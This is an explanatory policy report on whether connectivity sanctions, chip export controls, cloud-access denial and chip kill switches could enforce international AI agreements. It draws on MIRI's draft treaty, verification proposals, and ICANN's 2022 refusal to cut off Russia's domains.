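# Network Cutoffs and Connectivity Sanctions as a Way to Enforce AI Agreements

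## What a connectivity sanction is, and which AI agreements it might enforce

A connectivity sanction is a penalty that denies a state, firm or person a digital link or a service delivered over one. The state or coalition that imposes it is the sender, and whoever loses access is the target. The target may lose an undersea cable, but in practice it more often loses something like an email account, rented computing power, security updates or a bank's connection to other banks. A network cutoff is a narrower kind of connectivity sanction that applies to the internet links themselves.

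People who want governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence are interested in connectivity sanctions because an agreement needs some way to deal with states that break it or never join. A diplomatic protest does the violator little harm, while a military strike could do great harm to everyone. Denying access is somewhere between the two in severity. It can make the forbidden activity impossible, for instance by taking away the computers it needs, or it can leave the activity possible but penalize the government for it, in the hope that the government changes its mind. A sanction may work well in one of these ways and badly in the other.

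A connectivity sanction differs from a national shutdown, in which a government disconnects its own population, as Iran's did in 2026. A government can do this because the operators inside its borders depend on its licences and answer to its police. A foreign government imposing a sanction has no such hold on the target's operators. It can order companies under its own law to stop serving the target, but every link that runs through another country stays up unless that country joins in.

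*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, distinguishes two powers. The "kill switch" is the power to disable a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs. The "long arm" is the power to make a provider hand over data that it holds abroad. European officials often complain of both at once, but only the first is a sanction in the sense used here. Companies can also cut off service on their own. SpaceX, which owned the Starlink satellite service and set its terms, limited Ukraine's use of it without an American order requiring it to.

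### Where a sender can deny access

When a laboratory rents AI chips in another country, its computer looks up the cloud company's address and sends a request. The request passes from the laboratory's internet provider through other networks, and probably along an undersea cable, to a data centre. The machines there run software that needs regular updates. At the end of the month, the laboratory's bank sends a payment instruction to the cloud company's bank. Whoever imposes a sanction could interfere at any of these points, each of which is controlled by a different party.

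| Layer | Who controls it | What its loss means |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and satellites | Telecom consortia and large technology firms own most undersea cables; coastal states license the landing points; companies such as SpaceX run satellite services | Less capacity and slower links. Isolation follows only where a country has very few routes out |
| Transit and peering | Transit providers, which carry other networks' traffic to the rest of the internet for a fee; exchange points, where networks swap traffic directly (peering) | Traffic takes longer and more crowded routes. If every transit provider refused, the target's networks would drop out of reach |
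| Names and addresses | ICANN, a non-profit body, coordinates the top of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses; five regional registries hand out the addresses | Sites become hard to find under their usual names, and other networks may reject routes to the target's addresses. The physical links still work |
| Cloud computing | Largely a few American firms (Amazon, Microsoft, Google), with Chinese rivals such as Alibaba | The customer loses rented machines, AI chips among them, and perhaps the data stored there |
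| AI models served over the internet | The developer, or a cloud firm that resells access | Requests fail at once. Models that the user has already downloaded keep running |
| Software updates | The software's vendor | Programs work as before at first, then collect unrepaired security holes |
| Payment messaging | SWIFT, a cooperative owned by banks, under Belgian law | Banks must send payment instructions by some slower or costlier route |

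Control is more concentrated in the lower half of the table. Thousands of networks exchange traffic, so a determined country can usually find another one to connect to, but a customer of one company's cloud has a single supplier, which can close the account. A product, service or link with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others is usually called a chokepoint.

Two cases in Chavez's essay suggest how strong a chokepoint can be against a small target. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to a Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision. It later withdrew that statement as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service for the whole institution. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed to bar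 American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer, which would have ended its access to dollars. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble with its own regulator, though, and neither case involves a government with an army, a domestic software industry and other allies.

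The table leaves out AI chips because they are physical goods, which states restrict through export controls (laws that forbid supplying listed goods, technology or services abroad without a licence). Export controls and connectivity sanctions still belong together, because a laboratory that cannot buy chips can rent them through the cloud (known as remote access). Banning only sales or only rentals therefore leaves a gap.

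### Two directions of denial

A sender can withhold inputs from the target or shut the target's services out of the sender's market. American restrictions on chip sales to China are the standard example of withholding. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new restrictions around the November summit between the two countries' presidents. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take two models offline was also a form of withholding, although it named no target country and covered foreigners everywhere.

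The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, instead denied a foreign company its customers in the sender's country. Chavez notes that Washington let existing American users receive updates for a while, which points to an awkward feature of such bans, that the sender's own citizens are the first to lose a service.

To withhold something effectively, the sender must control a thing the target needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, while effective exclusion requires a market that the target's companies would hate to lose. A coalition of rich countries might have such a market without controlling anything the target needs. It could then bar a non-party's AI services from its app stores and clouds even if it made no chips. But exclusion takes away revenue and leaves the target's data centres running. It also does little against a developer that publishes its model for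 anyone to download, since users in the coalition's market can run their own copies.

### How training and running a model work

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer uses them to predict the next fragment of a word (a token) in a stretch of text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The full set of adjustments is called the gradient. The computer applies it and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights further by rewarding the model for things like writing code that runs.

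Running a model, which is called inference, does not change its weights. Someone who has the weights loads them onto chips and enters a question, and the chips produce an answer one token at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model without the developer, which is why the weights matter so much to any attempt to deny access to it.

The processing power that all this consumes is called compute, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for the main phase of training at

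training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and trains on ten trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so ten thousand of them would need a little under six months. Running the finished model is far cheaper per use. Each token of output takes roughly two operations per weight, so a thousand-token answer costs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds of one chip's time. (The model is too big for one chip, so in reality a dozen or more share the work.)

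Training also moves far more data than answering users does. During training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model has to repeatedly combine its gradient with the other groups' gradients. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is two terabytes per exchange. A thousand-token answer is a few kilobytes of text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference. Inspectors would confine chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and an outside connection fast enough for questions and answers but too slow for gradients. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

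Proposals for AI agreements usually set their limits in compute, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge is a second-best choice. They would prefer a rule that allows a system only when its developer can show it is safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that. The size of a training run is sometimes a fair proxy for the danger of the resulting system, and governments can write a limit on it into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The run in the example would fall between the two thresholds.

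Compute also appeals to negotiators because it comes from physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of those chips and does most of the specialised packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that goes with them. So in principle, a coalition that included the right few countries could track every new AI chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

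Existing chips are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them, but Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for the physical location of only 15%. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is around ten thousand H100s, the size of the cluster in the example above, but may miss smaller ones. If better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, the limit has to be lowered to stay effective, and the sites that could break it become smaller and easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new chips or the supervision of known ones when this happens. Scher and Thiergart add that agreements may one day have to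 cover inference and the later rounds of training.

### AI agreements in December 2026

No agreement between states yet sets a compute limit, and none provides for cutting off a state that misbehaves.

The best-known AI agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Even then, it would be an arrangement between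 a government and companies it can already fine, sue or regulate, and it would bind no other state.

Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal, which the government wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: AI does what people want and people can step in when it does not; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check their work; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. The announcement mentions no penalty for a country that ignores them. A penalty would be hard to attach, because a country imposing one would first have to decide what counts as breaching a guardrail such as the fourth.

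The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report to a joint conference on what they have done, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention contains no compute threshold and no trade or access penalty, and it does not cover national defence.

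The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have so far only held talks. Their first AI dialogue took place during trade consultations in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but produced a promise of further talks and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

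The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and gives no terms, so this is weak evidence of what they agreed. The same article says that Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. The United States is therefore already denying China access to AI inputs under US law, without any AI agreement for China to have broken.

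The closest thing to an agreement enforced by the threat of losing access is a bargain between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Washington has promised the Emirates a continued supply of American chips as long as they keep to security terms, with audits and joint oversight, and officials have called the promise "ironclad". Chavez regards it as a supply assurance to a favoured buyer, well short of a law. By implication, though, a breach would release Washington from the promise. The terms are mostly meant to stop American technology from leaking to third parties, and they hardly address whether the Emirates train dangerous models.

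Researchers' proposals go further than governments have. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed schemes for international AI agreements. Seven would send inspectors to data centres or let them make challenge visits, and three include export controls on AI chips. Only one, a draft agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, would also restrict cloud access for non-parties. The comparison covers technical measures but not the institutions that would punish violations, so it would not show a penalty clause in any of the other seven.

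## The case for denying violators chips, cloud services and network access

The target of an ordinary trade embargo can evade it by trading with somebody else. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a stronger method, in which a government that controls the hub of a network can shut the target out of the whole network, cutting off its dealings even with countries that have no dispute with it.

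Farrell and Newman start from the way networks grow. A bank gets more out of a messaging system that most other banks already use, so new members join the biggest system and make it bigger. When SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a competitor with a better service would also have had to persuade thousands of banks to switch at the same time. SWIFT's founders wanted quicker and safer messages, not a means of coercion. But a government with legal authority over such a hub can read the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or order the hub to stop serving someone, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. Friendlier banks elsewhere were little help to Iran,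 because they used SWIFT too.

A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, and here Farrell and Newman found a sharp difference between finance and the internet. The internet does have hubs. Roughly 300 undersea cables carried 97% of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. The United States used this position to spy but not to cut other states out, partly because it had no legal machinery for making internet companies do so, and partly because several administrations thought an open internet was good for American business and influence. So in 2019 Farrell and Newman, whose theory of networks as weapons is the best known, did not expect Washington to turn the internet into a chokepoint. The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 suggests that Washington has since found such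 powers over AI models, but power over models is still very different from power over cables.

### Why AI chips look like a chokepoint

Frontier AI chips depend on a few companies for their design and manufacture, as well as for lithography machines, which ASML makes, and fast memory, which three firms make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips. TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, describes this concentration and relies on it heavily.

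The four steps depend on one another. A country that learns to design good chips still needs a plant to make them, the plant needs ASML's machines, and a finished processor without fast memory spends most of its time waiting for data. A coalition that fully controls any one step can therefore block an outsider, which would have to replace all four. China has got furthest in replacing them and already makes some notable AI chips of its own.

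Chips are hard to replace for a different reason from SWIFT. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, so a large enough group could in principle switch together to its own software. TSMC's customers can't replace it just by leaving together, because they would still need to know how to make the chips. But once a rival has mastered the process, its customers can switch without waiting for the rest of the world. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, so applying their theory to AI chips extends it, though in a natural way.

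Supporters see two further advantages in denying chips. A country that cannot replace its ageing chips will have fewer useful ones within a few years. Denial can also be fairly narrow. AI chips have unusually large fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips and let the phone chips through. Disconnecting a country's internet, by contrast, would affect laboratories and everyone else alike.

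Governments can also order cloud companies to stop renting chips to a violator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates suspending cloud accounts as highly feasible and already widely used. But a suspended customer can move to a provider in a less strict country, and suspension doesn't affect a laboratory that uses its own machines.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed plans for using these chokepoints, a draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues. MIRI is an American non-profit whose leaders believe that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

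The plan is severe because of that belief. If one project anywhere can kill everyone, a ban that most states obey is not enough. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to apply to states that never sign it.

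It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low. The trillion-weight model used earlier as an example would take sixty times the 10²⁴ FLOP allowed, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, used about three times that limit.

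Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on machines they have never seen. Each member would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into declared facilities. The number 16 comes from a calculation. An H100 running in a low-precision format at half its rated speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. To reach the ban, they would need

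10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is two years. Reaching the 10²² threshold for inspection would take them about a week. In other words, a cheat with the largest cluster that escapes monitoring would have to run it day and night for two years to break the main limit.

This margin does not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could take about 80 days to reach a capability that once required 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, before the governing council has to agree.

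The draft would normally allow members to sell AI chips to each other, but sales of AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members would face a "presumption of denial". Members would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, a category that starts at the 28-nanometre process and so includes many products unrelated to AI. That is much broader than the narrow denial that supporters advertise. The draft would control sales between members more strictly for chip-making machines than for chips, because a factory can keep producing for many years after its government quits the agreement.

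The draft is less strict about cloud services. A company from a non-party could still rent chips inside a member state, where inspectors would check what it ran. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals, and on the use of AI models over the internet, only as further steps if the coalition needs them. One reason to allow rentals is that inspectors can supervise rented chips but may not be able to supervise chips a non-party owns. Another is that the coalition could later cut off a government that had come to rely on rented chips.

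### From a complaint to the use of force

Articles XI and XII set out what happens to a suspected violator. A member that suspects another of a secret training run notifies the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues think AI moves too fast for that. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, for an inspection. If the council agrees, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action under Article XII.

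Article XII applies to members and non-members alike. It authorises "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence or is about to, and the draft treats any unauthorised run over the limits as an attempt to do so. Except in an emergency, governments should begin with trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. A government that does this must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, may not use the operation to take territory or topple a regime, and must stop once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate. (The legality of such attacks is a question of its own.)

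Neither article mentions disconnecting a country from the internet, although "trade restrictions" is broad enough to cover a ban on cloud or AI services.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that writing enforcement measures into a treaty makes war less likely. It reasons that governments that take the danger seriously may attack a rival's project whether or not a treaty mentions such attacks, so a treaty should give them other things to try first and a way to check their suspicions. A clear threat, if believed, may also deter the target without anyone having to carry it out. Restricting chips, cloud services and trade is valuable in this scheme mainly because it gives governments several steps to take between a diplomatic note and an air strike.

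The collective procedure is better suited to small violators than to the two most important members, the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and the draft has no rule that stops a member from voting on its own case. If Washington accused Beijing, Beijing could block both the inspection and the finding, and Washington could do the same if Beijing accused it. Under Article XII, one government may still act alone and face review by the council afterwards, but it could use its veto there too.

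It is also not always clear whom to punish. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors may have to work out whether a cloud provider or its customer broke the rules, and whether a government was behind the company. They propose more intermediate responses than the MIRI draft does, such as demanding that a cluster pause temporarily or imposing a partial penalty. A pause is easier to undo after a mistake than a sanctions regime, so it suits the ambiguous cases that inspectors would probably meet most often.

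Leaving the agreement would be slow and expensive. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chip-making machines or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept building weapons through years of sanctions. They sketch two tougher options. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Or chips could need periodic licences from several governments, so that a departing state's chips would stop working. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make withdrawing such licences one of their main penalties.

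An off switch inside the chip is the most thorough penalty proposed in this debate, because the target could not avoid it by finding another supplier. But the technology is immature, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the main objection as political. Many states would refuse to run their economies on machines that a foreign government can turn off.

### Whether part of the world is enough

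In a later post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI's team addressed the objection that some countries will stay out. The team wrote that these countries could hire researchers away from member states, sell AI services more cheaply by skipping safety costs, and host secret projects for members who want to cheat. Small countries might hesitate to join if they had to help pay for monitoring everyone else.

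The proposed remedy combines rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computers for purposes such as medical research, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and chip-making machines, and they could not sell AI services in the coalition's markets. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

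The NPT is a precedent for trading access for restraint, as its 191 member states accept limits on weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same bargain to AI with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states that pass inspection could buy top AI chips in bulk. This version does not require a halt to AI development, so a government could support denying chips without sharing MIRI's fear of extinction.

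MIRI's argument that a partial coalition can work depends heavily on which countries join. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right as things stand, but it gives little reason to think a coalition without China would work.

Ageing chips would also constrain an outsider less than one might expect. Suppose an outsider loses a fifth of its chips every year and can't replace any. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the remaining chips can still train the equivalent of a model 2.4 times as large each year (0.8 × 3). Ageing helps the coalition only if algorithmic progress slows sharply. It might, because much of that progress comes from laboratories that would have stopped, and MIRI expects a state with few chips to need many years of research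 to make up the difference. But then the coalition would depend heavily on restrictions on research, which are much harder to police than chip sales.

Another group has proposed a plan that does not rely on the superpowers. A summary posted by eva b on the same forum describes a coalition of middle powers that would use export controls and limits on imports of outsiders' AI services to press other countries, including the United States and China, to accept a halt. Its penalties rise to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. Middle powers hold some of the chokepoints, since ASML is Dutch and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. But isolating the United States or China would also badly hurt the coalition's members, who would have to stay united throughout.

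### What the proposals include and leave out

In their comparison of eight schemes, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs. Inspectors must make sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no hidden chips remain elsewhere. Refusing chips to outsiders is a way to control where new ones go. If it works perfectly, inspectors have to find the hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. As a crude fallback, governments could stop production at the few factories that make the chips.

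Their counts show how many of the eight schemes contain each form of denial:

| Measure | Schemes, out of eight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bandwidth or latency | 5 | Slow the connections between chips, so that they can answer users but cannot train large models together |
| Kill switches | 4 | Disable chips that break the rules |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 | Keep new chips out of the wrong countries |
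| Export controls on chip-making equipment | 2 | Prevent outsiders from building factories |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | 2 | Tell providers who is renting their chips |
| Limits on non-parties' cloud access | 1 | Stop outsiders from renting chips |
| Cutting a country's internet links | Not listed | |

The bandwidth limits in the five schemes would apply every day inside monitored data centres, mostly to operators who had done nothing wrong, and the outside world could still reach the models that run there. They therefore serve a different purpose from network cutoffs. Only MIRI's scheme restricts cloud access, and the restriction is the optional step described above. The most detailed proposals for these agreements would thus deny violators chips, but they contain little about denying them cloud services and do not include disconnecting anyone from the internet.

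The schemes also set different limits on training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, and two other schemes would ban it above 10²⁷. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about four months, and a government can hardly buy that many chips without some supplier knowing. Sixteen chips would need two thousand years. With the limit at 10²⁴, a hundred chips could break it in under four months, so export controls would have to stop purchases that small. The case for denial is therefore strongest if dangerous models take a very large amount of compute to train.

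### What has to be true for denial to work

The chokepoints have to last as long as the agreement does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years and think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, but MIRI wants a halt that may last for decades. Using a chokepoint also gives the countries it is used against a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman report that when Washington moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing began to seriously reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. Other governments that feared the same treatment had reason to do the same.

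The coalition also has to hold together. Scher and Thiergart considered a version in which all members share one list of countries that may not receive chips, and found it hard to protect against a member that later changes its mind. The members with the most valuable technology would face the most pressure to do so, both from their own exporters and from the target. Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign, as a state, a treaty that China helps to run. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT. That might work, but it would leave the most important chip factories outside the formal membership.

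Finally, the target has to need what the coalition withholds. Farrell and Newman expect a state to be less vulnerable the more self-sufficient it is. A country that owns no AI chips and wants to train a frontier model depends almost completely on foreign suppliers. A country that already has a large stock could continue for some years, and one that only wants to run a downloaded model needs far fewer chips. Apart from the United States, China is the country most able to train a dangerous model against the coalition's wishes, and probably the one that needs foreign chips least. MIRI's plan gives China a seat on the Executive Council but includes no good way to respond if China declines.

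## The case for keeping the internet out of sanctions

None of the detailed plans for AI agreements would disconnect a country from the internet, but Ukraine once asked for something close to it. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to Göran Marby, then head of ICANN. Fedorov (2022) asked him to revoke Russia's top-level domains (.ru, .рф and .su), help cancel the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, which hold copies of the top level of the domain name system. Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the invasion possible and that cyberattacks were stopping Ukrainians from communicating. In a separate letter, he asked RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and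 parts of Central Asia, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members.

Marby refused Ukraine's request on 2 March, and RIPE NCC refused on 10 March. People involved in ICANN seemed broadly to support ICANN's refusal, according to *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* on Kevin Murphy's trade site, Domain Incite. Andrew Sullivan, who led the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, thought that cutting another country off the internet was as wrong as a government cutting off its own.

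### What the requests would have done

A browser looking for example.ru sends the name to a resolver, a computer usually run by the user's internet provider. The resolver finds the operator of .ru through a root server, then queries that operator about example.ru and eventually gets the site's numerical address. The root servers answer from the root zone, a list that ICANN maintains. If ICANN had deleted .ru from the list, .ru names would have stopped working once the resolvers' stored copies expired. The sites' servers would have stayed online. A site that also had a .com name would still have worked under that name, as Campbell and Gahnberg (2022) point out in an Internet Society brief, *Impact of Ukraine’s Requests to Block Russia’s Access to the Internet*.

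Withdrawing addresses would have worked more slowly. RIPE NCC keeps a register of who holds which addresses and signs records that other networks can check before they accept a route, but it carries no traffic for its members. Russian networks could have kept using the withdrawn addresses, which are settings in their own equipment, and RIPE NCC (2022) expected little immediate effect on Russian traffic. If RIPE NCC had later given the same addresses to someone else, two networks would have announced them, and data would have gone to one or the other depending on where the sender was. Campbell and Gahnberg note that no protocol exists for handling this. RIPE NCC also pointed out that operators who wanted to block Russian traffic relied on the register to recognise it.

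The other two requests would have hurt the Russian state even less. The root servers in Russia only shorten the path for queries from local networks, and any operator can keep its own copy of the root zone. Cancelling certificates would have made browsers warn people away from Russian banks and shops. The Russian government could have got new certificates from an issuer under its influence, according to *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, an open letter by Woodcock, Groothuis and colleagues (2022).

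Any of this would hardly have affected a laboratory training a forbidden AI model. Its chips exchange gradients over cables inside the building and don't need domain names to connect to each other.

### Authority and neutrality

Marby replied that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority" (OnlineDomain printed his reply in full in *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!*, 2022). When ICANN changes the entry for a country's domain, it mainly checks that the request came from the authorised people in that country, and its agreed policies do not let it remove a domain because another country asks. Independent organisations run the root servers, and other companies issue the certificates. RIPE NCC said much the same about its own powers, which are defined by its members' policies and Dutch law.

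The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, asked who would have made the decision. Ukraine had addressed ICANN's chief executive and the manager of the root zone as if the two could act alone. The group argued that if they could, the slow process by which engineers, companies, governments and civil society agree on ICANN's policies would end. It preferred to ask whether ICANN's community could write a rule for transferring a country's domain to a new manager when the state misuses it. It expected many operators of national domains to resist such a rule because it might one day apply to them.

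ICANN lacked authority under the rules as they stood in 2022, but governments could give it a new mandate, perhaps in an AI treaty. Defending its refusal therefore also requires an argument that they shouldn't.

That argument is neutrality. Networks use ICANN's root zone voluntarily, because everyone else does, and this shared use makes a domain name lead to the same place from anywhere. But the root zone is public, and a country that feared deletion could easily set up its own version. Woodcock and colleagues thought that any country facing this sanction would probably do so immediately and that others would follow. The internet would then have several conflicting directories. Russia had already prepared for something like this. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law made providers install equipment for filtering and rerouting traffic, and the authorities tested running the Russian network in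 isolation, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Reflecting on the Internet community's response to the Ukraine invasion* (2024). The federation thinks the refusal was right but worries that a single board of directors has the power to fragment the root.

The registries are only partly neutral. At the start of the war, RIPE NCC's board resolved that political disputes and war should not affect the means to communicate, but RIPE NCC must also obey European sanctions law. Badiei's *Sanctions and the Internet* recounts that the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed in 2020 that internet addresses are "economic resources". RIPE NCC must therefore freeze the addresses of any member on the sanctions list, and it gives such members no new ones. A freeze normally stops members from selling or transferring their addresses but lets them keep using them, so their traffic continues. In practice, RIPE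 NCC enforces the law against listed members and refuses to punish a whole nationality.

Some in RIPE's own community wanted it to do more. The Russian military had registered networks, and ten Oever (2022), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected on RIPE's mailing list that the registry was helping to keep the military connected while it bombed a television tower in Kyiv. He added that human rights belong to people and communities, so they cannot justify serving an army. This is a fair criticism of the board's resolution, but it doesn't support Ukraine's request, which covered every Russian member.

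For an AI agreement, both arguments apply only to common infrastructure. States already control chip exports under their own laws, and Nvidia was not set up to serve all countries equally. The world also doesn't need a single set of chips the way it needs a single set of internet addresses. If a target builds its own processors, everyone else's keep working. The sender loses sales and some future leverage, which may matter a great deal, but it has not damaged a system that third countries depend on. The same is true of cloud computing, where a rival provider in another country doesn't make Amazon's machines harder to reach.

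### Citizens and outside information

Marby told Fedorov that people need broad internet access to get reliable information, so cutting Russians off would strengthen the propaganda Fedorov wanted to stop. The Internet Governance Project likewise argued that isolation would further Putin's agenda. It thought Russia was already losing the propaganda war because so much information was flowing, and noted that Ukrainian networks could block Russian addresses themselves if attacked. Woodcock and colleagues added that almost everyone who uses a .ru name is a civilian, and that military networks are unlikely to depend on outside name servers.

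How much this access achieved is hard to judge. The war was still going on two years later, and Russia's government had been blocking sites for its own population since 2012. The argument doesn't depend on Russians turning against the war, though. It is enough that a cutoff would have taken independent news from people who had it and done little to the army. (The harm that a full disconnection does to a population is a larger matter.)

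The Internet Governance Project supported economic sanctions on Russia's capacity to wage war but objected to using the internet's registries for that purpose. Someone who accepts this objection can consistently favour denying a state AI chips, because a chip embargo leaves everyone's access to news intact.

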